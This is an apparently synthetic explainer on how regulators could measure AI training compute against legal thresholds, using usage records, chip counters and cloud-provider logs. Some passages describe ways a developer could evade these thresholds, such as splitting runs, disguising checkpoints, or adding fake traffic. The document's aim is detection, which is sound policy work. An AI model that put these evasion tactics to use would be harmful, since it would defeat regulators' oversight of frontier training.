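Usage records can show how much computation two models share if each model's file identifies the records behind it. The base in the example accounts for about 49 million hourly chip records, and each copy adds about 7 million. When the inspector combines the two files, the base's records appear twice with the same chips and hours, so the method for removing duplicate reports also removes these duplicates. About 62.5 million records remain, which gives 9×10^25 FLOP. Petrie and Aarne's lists would give the same result, because both copies would carry the base's session numbers.

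When two copies were trained from the same base model, avoiding double counting depends on someone having kept the base's records, possibly for years, and noted which checkpoint each copy started from. If another company published the base openly, the inspector may have only the developer's announced figure for its computation. That figure is enough if the inspector knows that both copies started from that base, because the inspector can then subtract it once from the sum of the two copies' totals.

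If only the two copies' totals survive and nobody knows how the copies are related, the true figure can be anywhere from the larger total to the sum, here 8×10^25 to 1.6×10^26 FLOP. The experts' maximum is always the lowest value in that range, but for ten unrelated models the true figure is the sum of their totals.

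## How accurate is the total if every record is truthful?

An inspector can find the right records, count each one once and still get the wrong total, because the figures in the records are estimates. The 30,000-chip run took 1.04×10^26 FLOP, less than 4% above California's threshold, so a small error could change whether the run is found to exceed it. Adding up 72 million records almost eliminates some kinds of error but doesn't reduce others.

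### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose every hourly record is wrong by about 10%, some too high and some too low, with no connection between them. The errors then mostly cancel. For n records of equal size with independent errors of typical size s, the relative error in the total is

s / √n = 10% / √72,000,000 ≈ 0.001%

If each chip instead had its own permanent error, there would be only 30,000 independent errors, but the total would still be within about 0.06% of the true value.

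Now suppose every record is 10% too high or too low for the same reason, such as a wrong figure for utilisation. Nothing cancels, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.93×10^26 to 1.14×10^26 FLOP. More records would not help. Many real errors are partly random and partly shared, and then the error in the total is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two records. With a correlation of just 0.01, the total is off by about 1%, or roughly 850 times as much as with independent errors.

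Both kinds appear in a study of NVIDIA's own chips. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, estimate utilisation from two readings:

utilisation ≈ tensor activity × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

The clock speed matters because a chip slows down to limit its heat and power use, doing the same work per cycle but completing fewer cycles per second. Each clock reading is a snapshot, and on one H100 under steady load the speed varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. The error from using snapshots is mostly random. In a 50-minute test on a newer chip, readings taken every 30 seconds gave an estimate of utilisation accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

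The shared error comes from padding. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any leftover space with zeros. The counters include the work done on those zeros, which typically made utilisation look one to two percentage points too high in the researchers' tests. For the 30,000-chip run, a reading of 41% or 42% instead of 40% would give a total of 1.06×10^26 or 1.09×10^26 FLOP.

### An error budget for the 30,000-chip run

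Each row of the table changes one thing about the estimate. The true total is 1.04×10^26 FLOP throughout.

| Error | Estimated total (10^26 FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 10% errors in the hourly records | 1.04 | ±0.001% |
| Padding counted as useful work | 1.06 to 1.09 | +2.5 to +5% |
| One seven-day job left out or wrongly included | 0.96 or 1.11 | ±7% |
| Shared 10% error in utilisation | 0.93 to 1.14 | ±10% |
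| Averages multiplied across two chip types | 1.17 | +12.5% |
| 15 idle days counted as training | 1.19 | +15% |
| 8-bit and 16-bit peak speeds confused | 0.52 or 2.07 | −50% or +100% |
| Peak speed used instead of achieved speed | 2.59 | +150% |

If the records contain only chip-hours, the estimator has to assume a utilisation figure. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the usual range for training language models, which puts the run between 5.2×10^25 and 1.56×10^26 FLOP. The 50% that the European Commission assumes in its examples would give 1.3×10^26 FLOP. Using peak speed avoids the assumption and gives an upper limit, but that limit is two and a half times the true figure.

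Counter readings are much better than an assumption, but an error of 10% is still realistic. Pedersen and colleagues compared their estimates with the utilisation that training software reported for 608 jobs. The averages were 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two figures for an individual job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. For the largest jobs, which used 5,888 chips each, the difference was 1.5 points on a reported utilisation of 13.6%, or about a tenth. The close match between the averages is of little use to a regulator, because a threshold applies to one model at a time.

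**Number format.** Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts operations equally at every precision, so the format matters only because it changes the peak speed in the formula. A speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second is about 40% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 40% by the 8-bit peak doubles the total, and the reverse mistake halves it. Such mistakes are easy to make when reusing somebody else's figures. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so anyone who reuses its percentages has to use that peak too.

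Many runs mix formats. Suppose half of a run's operations use 16-bit numbers, with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and half use 8-bit numbers, with a peak of 2×10^15. The chip spends twice as long on the 16-bit half, so the right peak is the harmonic mean:

1 / (0.5/10^15 + 0.5/(2×10^15)) = 1.33×10^15 FLOP per second

At full clock speed and 30% tensor activity, that gives the correct 4×10^14. An ordinary average of the two peaks would be an eighth too high. For chips that run several formats at once, Erben and colleagues suggest the cautious shortcut of using the smallest format's peak, which would overstate the total here by half. The tensor-activity reading is the same whatever the format, so the developer has to supply the proportion of each format.

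When a run uses several types of chip, calculating each record separately avoids the error of multiplying averages across them, as long as the inspector has the right peak speed for each type. Small differences in peak speed matter. The Commission rounds the A100's peak to 300 trillion FLOP per second, while some developers use 312 trillion. Rounding down the peak speed in the 30,000-chip run by the same proportion, about 4%, would put its total at 9.97×10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold.

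Chips can sit idle while a job holds them. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the chips were active for 61% of their allocated time. They had a program loaded but did almost nothing for another 15%, and had no program loaded for the remaining 24%. Training jobs wasted less of the time that a program was loaded, with chips nearly inactive for 13% of it.

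Idle time inflates the total if utilisation is measured only while the chips are busy and then multiplied by all the allocated hours. If the developer had reserved the 30,000 chips for 115 days and left them idle for 15 of those days, this method would give 1.19×10^26 FLOP, about 15% too high. There is no such error if the utilisation figure includes idle time. A large company would probably waste less time than a university, and Meta's loss of 3 to 5% of GPU time to failures suggests a smaller correction.

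An honest mistake about which model a job trained misattributes all of that job's records at once. If the run consisted mostly of seven-day jobs, there would be only about 15 of them, too few for mistakes to cancel reliably. Leaving one out would lower the total to 9.6×10^25 FLOP. A separate problem is that even a perfect measurement would include work that the law excludes, such as recomputed activations.

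An inspector can combine errors that have unrelated causes by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. With errors of 10% for utilisation, 5% for idle time and 7% for attribution, the combined error is about 13%. The estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.90×10^26 and 1.17×10^26 FLOP. Nearly all of that range comes from the two larger errors, so removing the idle-time error would only reduce the combined error from 13% to 12%.

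### Two totals from real projects

Two projects published in 2026 show how much depends on the legal rule and how much on the quality of the measurements.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a data set of almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text, and several small language models trained on it. The developers collected every related Slurm job and found 16,044 GPU-hours on H100 chips. Producing the final data set took 6,145 of those hours, and they class the rest as exploratory development. They had not tracked utilisation for every job, so they assumed 20%:

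6,145 × 3,600 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.2 ≈ 4.4×10^21 FLOP

Utilisation in the main training runs ranged from 13 to 30%, which would put the total between 2.8×10^21 and 6.6×10^21. Even that range may be too high, because producing the data set mainly involved generating text, which often uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity.

The choice of rule makes a bigger difference. One of the models, with 594 million parameters, took 843 GPU-hours to train. The developers released the data set publicly, so the Commission's rule excludes the hours spent generating it and the model's total is 843. If they had kept the data private, the total would have been about 6,990 hours, more than eight times as much. The developers divide the data-generation hours equally among four models, which gives this model a total of 2,379 hours. None of these figures includes the computation for 81,264 requests to Google's Gemini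 2.5 Pro, which supplied examples for training the models that generated the data.

For EngGPT2, an Italian language model, measurement matters more than the rule. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, report the A100 hours and utilisation for each phase of training:

| Phase | GPU-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5×10^22 |
| Training on long documents | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1×10^20 |
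| Mid-training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1×10^21 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Varied, well below 10% | 3.6×10^20 |
| Total | 253,000 | | 5.7×10^22 |

Pre-training accounts for 97% of the total, so it hardly matters how a rule treats the later phases. Post-training included some evaluation, which the Commission would exclude, but the whole phase contributed only 0.6%. Assuming 50% utilisation throughout, however, would have given 1.4×10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 that the Commission treats as a rough sign of a general-purpose model. The measured total is below 10^23, though the developers consider the model general-purpose anyway. Measuring utilisation well in pre-training alone would have been nearly enough, because applying that phase's 21% to all the hours would have overstated the total by only about 4%.

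### How much disagreement is acceptable?

The Commission lets developers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A developer that reported 1.04×10^26 FLOP would comply if the true figure were between 7.3×10^25 and 1.35×10^26. The margin is wide partly because developers have to make some estimates before training finishes.

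Erben and colleagues want developers to report two estimates, one based on hardware and one on the number of parameters and tokens. They cite earlier research which found that the two can differ by up to a factor of two. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the average difference was a factor of 1.4. EngGPT2 fits this pattern. It uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives

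6 × 3×10^9 × 2.5×10^12 = 4.5×10^22 FLOP

The formula's estimate is about a fifth below the hardware-based total. Rounding the number of parameters may explain part of the gap. The formula also leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, although for Llama 3.1 405B this omission lowered the estimate by only about 6%.

The experts would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. This is a very weak test, because a developer could report 1.1×10^25 FLOP for the 30,000-chip run, about a tenth of the true figure, and still pass. The experts suggest that a regulator could also ask for a more detailed justification of each estimate, which seems sensible for any gap much larger than twofold. They acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures can't reliably detect fraud.

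Agreement between the two estimates can also be misleading. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that a common measure, model FLOP utilisation, comes from the number of tokens processed per second and the operations each token requires, with no reading from the chip's counters. Putting it into the hardware formula gives

chips × time × peak speed × (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (chips × peak speed) = tokens × FLOP per token

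The number of chips and their peak speed cancel, leaving the same calculation as the other method, so the two estimates will agree even if the figure for FLOP per token is badly wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found such an error in a job on 288 GPUs. The training software reported 54% utilisation, but the counters showed 26%. The software had misjudged the size of part of the model, and correcting this reduced the software's figure to 18%. A regulator should therefore ask for a hardware-based estimate that uses counter readings.

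When the two estimates differ, Erben and colleagues recommend taking their harmonic mean, which is lower than their ordinary average. For estimates of 0.7×10^26 and 1.4×10^26 FLOP, the harmonic mean is 0.93×10^26 and the ordinary average is 1.05×10^26, so they fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. It would be better to find out why the estimates differ, since one of them may be wrong.

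### When the uncertainty includes the threshold

Ansari points out that a threshold depends on reliable measurement or reporting of training computation. If all plausible totals fall on the same side of the threshold, even a rough estimate is good enough. A range of 0.93×10^26 to 1.14×10^26 FLOP does not settle whether a run exceeded 10^26. If the 10% is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, and the regulator knows nothing else, the chance that the run exceeded the threshold is about 64%. That probability would justify further questions but would be a poor basis for a fine.

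When the range includes the threshold, the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that must show the run was over the threshold would fail, and so would a developer that must show it was under. Legislators could settle this in advance by assigning the burden to one of them, or by requiring developers to comply whenever the upper end of the range exceeds the threshold. With the Commission's 30% margin, the true total could be on either side of the EU threshold for any reported figure between 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25 FLOP. The Commission could reasonably ask to see the calculations for every model in that band.

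To narrow the range, the regulator should reduce the largest shared error. For the 30,000-chip run, that probably means obtaining counter readings, clock speeds and number formats, and checking them against the developer's token counts. The combined error would have to be well below 4% for the regulator to reach a confident answer.

A wrong answer very close to the threshold may not matter much for safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small differences in training computation tend to accompany small differences in performance. A model trained with 9.9×10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be much less capable than one trained with 1.04×10^26. The EU can also impose its strictest duties on a capable model below the threshold.

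Small percentage errors matter more when an inspector measures a whole site to check for undeclared training. The same study warns that a small share of all AI computation could fall within the margin of error. A million chips running at the speed in the example would perform about 3.5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A 5% error would be 1.7×10^26 FLOP, more than the entire 30,000-chip run.

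## Would the records reveal a run split over time?

Suppose a developer divides the 30,000-chip run into four 25-day stages, with a few weeks between them. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's last checkpoint. A regulator who receives the usage records sees four pieces of training, each about 2.6×10^25 FLOP, or roughly a quarter of California's threshold. The finished model still took 1.04×10^26 FLOP, the same as in an uninterrupted run.

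### Keeping a total for each model

Whether the regulator notices a split run depends on which usage it adds together. A total for each job would not reveal the split, because a seven-day job on these chips comes to only 7.3×10^24 FLOP. A total for each reporting period is hardly better. If all 30,000 chips ran continuously for a 92-day quarter, they would perform 9.5×10^25 FLOP, so the quarterly total for this cluster could never exceed 10^26 FLOP.

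A total for each model does work, as long as every stage takes over the total of the checkpoint it started from:

total after a stage = total of the starting checkpoint + FLOP performed during the stage

The running total is 2.6×10^25 FLOP after one stage, 5.2×10^25 after two and 7.8×10^25 after three. It passes 10^26 on the 22nd day of the last stage.

The regulator needs all three links between the stages, because if any one is missing, the run appears as two pieces, neither larger than 7.8×10^25 FLOP. Keeping each piece below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take much more work, because a single 25-day stage exceeds it. The developer would need at least 11 stages of about nine days each, and would have to hide all ten links between them, since any two stages together would exceed the threshold.

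### Ordinary retraining looks the same

Developers often retrain old models. Pistillo and Villalobos note that most leading language models undergo some form of fine-tuning, and Erben and colleagues think developers could be moving towards continuous training, in which computation builds up over long periods with no clear start or end. A company that released a model in January and improved it in April, July and October could leave the same usage records as a company that split one large run to avoid the law. The pattern is therefore not evidence of evasion, but it gives a regulator a reason to ask how the stages are related.

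The developer's plans can still affect when its duties begin. The law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to meet the threshold. A company that planned all four stages would have had duties from the beginning, while one that decided on each stage separately would acquire them only around the fourth. Usage records can't distinguish these two cases, though chip reservations and internal plans might. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to these definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify them, which is hard when a definition depends on intentions.

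For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the regulator when they commit to a programme they expect to exceed the threshold within a set time. This would work for a developer that plans a year ahead, but one that committed to only 25 days at a time would never have to make that forecast.

### Ways to link the stages

The easiest method is to ask the developer. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computation and time their training took, and to give this information to authorities on request. A regulator could also ask which checkpoint each stage started from. Honest answers would cause few false alarms, but a dishonest developer could claim that every stage started from random weights.

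Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the computation their developers report. Training the model in the example would have taken four times the computation that the developer reported for its last stage. But an honest developer could produce a similar mismatch by using a better training method or reusing an older model. The test would raise false alarms about the most efficient developers and could easily miss a fourfold understatement.

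The developer's training log is a more direct check. A language model with random weights initially predicts no better than chance, and its error falls steeply during the first few thousand steps. If the error is already low at the first step, the model had earlier training. A developer could forge the log, but the forgery would have to match the settings, the data and the later checkpoints.

The regulator could rely less on the developer's word by requiring a hash of the last checkpoint from each stage and a hash of the weights loaded at the start of the next. If the two hashes match, the files are the same, because it is practically impossible for different files to match by accident. However, a match doesn't show that one developer split a run, because many companies may load the same public model.

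A dishonest developer could defeat the hashes by changing one parameter slightly, which would produce a completely different hash but leave the model just as good. The regulator could instead compare the parameter values, which would still be nearly identical. The developer might then reorder the network's internal units, which rearranges the file without affecting what the model computes. It could also enlarge the network between stages. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expanding a trained model saves 20 to 76% of the computation, so honest developers have a reason to do this too.

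Comparing parameter values also requires access to the weights, which developers guard closely. Shavit's rule requires every run to start from verifiable random weights or come with a transcript of its earlier training, so there is no need to search for a match. A checkpoint would fail that test however well the developer disguised it.

The link between stages could also be stored with the weights. With the lists of counts proposed by Petrie and Aarne, the chips that load a checkpoint take over its list, so the second stage starts at 2.6×10^25 FLOP instead of zero, even if it begins a year after the first. The method can raise false alarms because the list includes everything that might have influenced the model, for example when two companies share a text-filtering service. It fails if the developer deletes the list and presents the checkpoint as ordinary data.

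Finally, the regulator could ignore the links and add up everything a customer ran. This catches the split run no matter how well the developer disguises its checkpoints, as long as the records cover all its chips. But as Erben and colleagues point out, a cloud provider's data gives only an upper bound on the size of a customer's training run. A customer that trained four unrelated models, each with 2.6×10^25 FLOP, would have the same total as the developer in the example.

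The number of false alarms also depends on the period over which the regulator adds up a customer's computation. With no time limit, a customer that kept just 3,000 chips busy would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two years and eight months. With a 12-month limit, a developer could wait five months between stages so that no 12-month total included more than three of them. The sum is probably most useful for deciding whom to question. If a customer's all-time total is below the threshold, the regulator does not need to look for links among its jobs.

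### Auditing or delaying outside data

A developer could present parts of one large run as several unrelated runs by removing the list of counts from a checkpoint, so that the next group of chips would start counting from zero. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose two ways to control data that enters a cluster without a list.

The cluster could require an audit:

1. The secure hardware computes a hash of the incoming data and adds the hash and the amount of data to its own list.
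2. An auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling parts of it and checking their sources, and signs the hash if people produced the data.
3. An inspector later checks that every hash on the list has an auditor's signature.

A checkpoint should fail this audit because a computer produced it, but it might be easy to overlook in a large data set. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes. If the developer hid the checkpoint among the text, it would make up about 1.3% of the data. An auditor who examined 100 random pieces would have a 73% chance of finding part of it, and examining 500 would raise the chance to 99.9%. These figures assume that the auditor would recognise a piece of a checkpoint, which the developer could make harder by encoding the parameters as plausible text, although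 this would make the file larger.

The alternative is for the chips to accept data only with proof that it has existed for a set time. An auditor could confirm having seen the data's hash that long ago, or the hash could appear in the history of a public blockchain, a shared record whose old entries are very hard to alter. This doesn't require anyone to inspect the data, but once the set time has passed, the chips accept even a disguised checkpoint and count the next stage from zero. The delay therefore slows splitting without preventing it.

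#### A cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay

In Petrie and Aarne's example, the hardware halts any run at 10^26 FLOP, and outside data has to be three months old. A developer that wants to reach 10^27 FLOP needs ten stages. They say this would take at least 30 months, but ten stages have only nine waits between them, which makes 27 months plus the time spent training. In general, if the target is n times the cap, then

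total time = (n − 1) × delay + target / speed of the cluster

The table applies this formula to two clusters whose chips work at the speed used throughout the example.

| | 30,000 chips | 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training time for 10^27 FLOP | 32 months | 3 months |
| Nine waits of three months | 27 months | 27 months |
| Total | 59 months | 30 months |

The delay makes training take nearly ten times as long on the large cluster, but less than twice as long on the small one. It most affects developers that could otherwise move fastest, which may be what a regulator wants. It affects a run that only just exceeds the cap much less. The 1.04×10^26 FLOP run would need a single wait and finish in a little over six months instead of a little over three.

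A developer with two models could avoid leaving chips idle during the delay by training one model while the other's checkpoint waits. Thirty thousand chips take about 96 days to reach the cap, slightly longer than the delay, so the whole cluster could stay in use for years.

#### What the delay would cost honest users

Honest developers would also have to wait until data was three months old before using it, unless an auditor approved it sooner. The wait would apply to recent news, newly licensed books and newly released public models. An auditor who approves only data produced by people could not approve a public model or another company's synthetic text. If a developer had nothing else to run, the wait would leave the 30,000 chips idle for three months, or about 65 million chip-hours.

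Serving customers raises a different problem, because their questions can't wait three months for an answer. Petrie and Aarne's allowance for small amounts of unexplained data would not help for long, because the hardware keeps a running total of what comes in. A service that answered 100 million requests a day, each containing 1,000 tokens at four bytes per token, would take in 400 gigabytes a day. In two days that would equal the size of the 0.8-terabyte checkpoint, so the service would soon have to shut down if the allowance were small enough to keep the checkpoint out. The operator would probably need separate chips for serving and training, with different limits for each.

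Urgent repairs would be easier. If a released model turns out to have a dangerous fault, its checkpoint can return to the cluster immediately as long as its list of counts is intact. The cap would still limit repairs. A model that had already used 9.9×10^25 FLOP could train for only about 23 more hours on the 30,000 chips, so a sensible agreement would include a quick way to approve more computation.

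### How the rules treat later training

California's SB 53 clearly adds the computation of the four stages together, because its total includes computation for later training and for any other material change that a developer makes to an earlier model. Its definitions do not specify when a change is material, so there is some room to argue about whether small changes count.

The European Commission reaches the same result because it treats a developer's later work as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third limit on modifications applies only to companies other than the original developer. A developer therefore can't exclude its fourth stage on the grounds that it added only a third to what came before.

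Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a more lenient rule for the now-revoked US executive order, which did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. They were concerned that a developer with a model below the threshold could improve it through heavy fine-tuning instead of training a new model from scratch, which might exceed the threshold. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training computation. They chose this figure because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement of about 2% in a language model's pre-training performance once it reached 14.4% of the initial computation.

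A 15% rule would spare developers from counting minor adjustments, and it would still cover the four-stage run, because each later stage uses as much computation as the first. But a developer could avoid the rule by using smaller stages. After the first 2.6×10^25 FLOP, a round of fine-tuning worth 14% of that amount would take the 30,000 chips about three and a half days. If the regulator judged each round separately, the developer could pass 10^26 FLOP after 21 rounds, and none of them would count toward the total. To prevent this, the regulator would have to apply the rule to all the rounds together.

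The vetoed California bill SB 1047 used a fixed amount instead of a percentage. Fine-tuning a model already covered by the bill would have created a new covered model if the company used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. The 3×10^25 FLOP threshold is 30% of the computation used to train a 10^26 FLOP model but only 3% for a 10^27 FLOP model. The European Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more computation.

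The difference between 15% and one third matters for current methods. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on post-training, which equals 25% of the computation it had used before that stage. This post-training would count under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, which sets the threshold at 15%. If another company had done the same work on DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed below the Commission's limit of one third.

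### When someone else trained a public base model

Suppose company A trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and publishes its weights. Company B downloads them and trains the model further with 2×10^25 FLOP. The final model took 1.1×10^26 FLOP in total, which is above California's threshold, but B's usage records cover less than a fifth of that. The records for the rest belong to A, which may be in another country or may have deleted them.

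Even if the regulator knew the exact total, it might have nobody to hold responsible. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself used or intends to use. On a literal reading, neither A nor B qualifies, because A's model is below the threshold and B used only 2×10^25 FLOP. A court could perhaps read the definition more broadly, since the computation for a frontier model includes the original training run.

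A similar gap exists in the EU. If A used 9×10^24 FLOP and B added 2×10^24, the total would be 1.1×10^25, above the EU threshold. But B used less than a third of A's computation, so it would not normally take on a developer's duties. Erben and colleagues recommend a rule that would close this gap by requiring notification whenever the original and added computation together will exceed the threshold, even if different companies perform them. The Commission can also act without a new rule. It uses the one-third limit only as a guide to whether a modification significantly changed the model, and it can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

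The outcome also depends on what A discloses. The published file shows how many parameters the model has, but not how many tokens A trained it on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 to 20 trillion tokens would take 6×10^24 to 1.2×10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold of 10^25. If B can neither learn nor estimate A's total, and A's model is not classified as a systemic risk, the Commission sets B's limit at a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3×10^22. That is 90 times lower than the limit B would have if it knew the total was 9×10^24. Once over that lower limit, B would take on a developer's duties but still could not work out whether its model was above 10^25.

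Sometimes B pays A to fine-tune the model on A's own chips and never downloads the weights. All the usage records then belong to A, even if B chose the data. The Commission decides case by case which company modified the model, and says control of the weights may be an important factor.

A regulator could keep a register of large public models, with a fingerprint of each model and an agreed estimate of its training computation. Companies that built on the same base model would then start from the same figure, and the regulator would have to investigate each base model only once. The register would be easiest to fill if developers published a signed total of the training computation with their weights. For models already in circulation, the regulator would have to rely on whatever the developers had disclosed.

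## Would the records reveal a run split among sites, providers or owners?

Developers already train single models across several data centres, mainly because few places can supply enough electricity to train a very large one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. It puts the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 at well over 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the industry analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft alone had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

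Researchers may also spread their work across sites because they lack a large cluster. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes a project in Wisconsin that divided AI training into "small bites" and ran them in spare GPU time at 13 sites. The logs of such a project would contain many short jobs in different places, much like those of a developer trying to hide a large run.

Suppose the 30,000-chip run is split evenly among three sites. The records from each site add up to 3.5×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but well below California's. The total for all three is 1.04×10^26 FLOP, which is above both. If one site's records are missing, the total falls to 6.9×10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold.

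Joining the records is fairly easy when the developer is honest. Each site's allocation software numbers its own jobs, so two unrelated jobs may both have the number 7001, and the inspector needs a site code to tell them apart. A run identifier attached at every site would then show which jobs belong to the same run.

### Training with infrequent synchronisation

In ordinary training, all the copies of a model combine their proposed changes after every step, which requires very fast links. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains how it works:

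1. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives the change it proposes.
3. The sites average their proposed changes.
4. A second update rule applies the average to the old parameters, and every site continues from the result.

With M sites, old parameters θ_old and new parameters θ_m at site m, the average change is

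Δ = (1/M) × Σ_m (θ_old − θ_m)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.94. The decreases of 0.10 and 0.06 average 0.08, so the simplest update rule sets the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's rule also carries over part of the previous change, which produces a much better model than plain averaging.

Synchronising every H steps divides the total data exchanged by H. The table shows the effect for a model with 400 billion parameters that trains for 100 days at 20 seconds per step. It assumes that a site sends its whole proposed change each time, at two bytes per parameter. The middle row uses the interval that Kryś and colleagues report for INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet.

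| Interval between exchanges | Exchanges in 100 days | Data sent by each site | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (20 seconds) | 432,000 | 346,000 terabytes | 320 gigabits per second |
| 38 minutes | 3,790 | 3,030 terabytes | 2.8 gigabits per second |
| 500 steps (2.8 hours) | 864 | 690 terabytes | 0.64 gigabits per second |

Google DeepMind's figures are of the same order. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation with eight data centres in which the newest version of the method reduced the required link speed from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. Google DeepMind has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks with the new method and 64.4% with conventional training.

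Providers measure the data entering and leaving their clusters, and sometimes bill for it, so an exchange of several hundred terabytes leaves a record. The original method would produce a large burst of traffic at regular intervals. Newer versions synchronise different parts of the model at different times, which turns each burst into a series of smaller transfers. The sites also no longer wait for one another, so a failure at one doesn't stop the rest, and their records lack the shared stops and restarts that might have connected them.

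The new method does create one very useful record. A central program merges the sites' work and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, so each site keeps reporting how many steps and tokens it has completed. An inspector who had that log could estimate each site's computation without any chip counters. If one site processed 4 trillion tokens for the 400-billion-parameter model, its share would be

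6 × 4×10^11 × 4×10^12 = 9.6×10^24 FLOP

Chips within each site still exchange results at every step. A power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated might therefore detect training at each site separately. It would not show that the sites were training the same model.

### Seferis and Fist's procedure

A developer could divide a run among cloud accounts so that no single account reached a threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find such runs in providers' records. They make five assumptions:

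1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model.
2. Providers can record the hardware and time each job used, its network traffic and its power draw, and how busy its chips were, without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can identify their customers.
4. Providers may report large jobs and the customers behind them, either to one another or to a central regulator. They can use codes instead of names.
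5. Customers want their models within a reasonable time.

For the fifth assumption, Seferis and Fist take 100 days as a typical training time and 18 months as roughly the longest a developer would accept. They consider the procedure a success if it forces an evader to train for three years or more, because other developers' models will have overtaken the evader's by then.

The procedure first sorts individual jobs using three limits: C for the amount of computation, R for its speed and B for the bandwidth between servers.

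1. If the customer declares that a job is training, label it "training".
2. Otherwise, compare the job's theoretical number of operations with C, its operations per second with R, and its bandwidth with B.
3. If the job reaches all three limits, label it "training". If it reaches one or two, label it "potentially training". If it reaches none, label it "non-training".

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 in this stage, because many smaller jobs may belong to one run. It would take 1,000 of the chips in the example about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP.

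The next stage examines one customer at a time. It takes all the customer's jobs that could be training and applies three tests to every period in which they ran, with C now set at the legal threshold:

1. For jobs that run one after another, add up the computation. Mark the customer for inspection if the total reaches C or the average speed reaches R.
2. For jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than an amount of data D, add up the computation and apply the same two limits.
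3. Combine successive and parallel jobs that exchange more than D, and apply the limits again.

R should be low enough that training a leading model below it would take at least three or four years. B should match the speed of the best links between GPUs. D should be the size of a leading model multiplied by the expected number of updates, then reduced by a "few orders of magnitude" for safety. For the model in the table, a thousandfold reduction would put D at 346 terabytes. A site that synchronised every 500 steps would send twice that much, so the procedure would connect its jobs to those at the other sites.

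Seferis and Fist give a good reason to rely on such crude measurements. A customer can disguise a training job by adding fake traffic or unrelated work, but this cannot reduce the computation that the training needs. They also argue that an ordinary training job has little reason to exchange data with the outside world, so large exchanges at regular intervals should stand out.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the test for parallel jobs would fail if parts of a model could train with almost no communication, because the test would find nothing to connect them. For instance, developers might train the smaller networks in a mixture of experts separately and combine them at the end. Researchers had done this only on a small scale. If it became practical for leading models, Seferis and Fist say, regulators might need checks built into the hardware.

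### How many customers would it flag?

Seferis and Fist offer an argument, not an experiment, but the effect of their speed limit is easy to calculate. Three years is about 9.5×10^7 seconds, so keeping 10^26 FLOP out of reach for that long requires

R = 10^26 / (9.5×10^7) ≈ 1.06×10^18 FLOP per second

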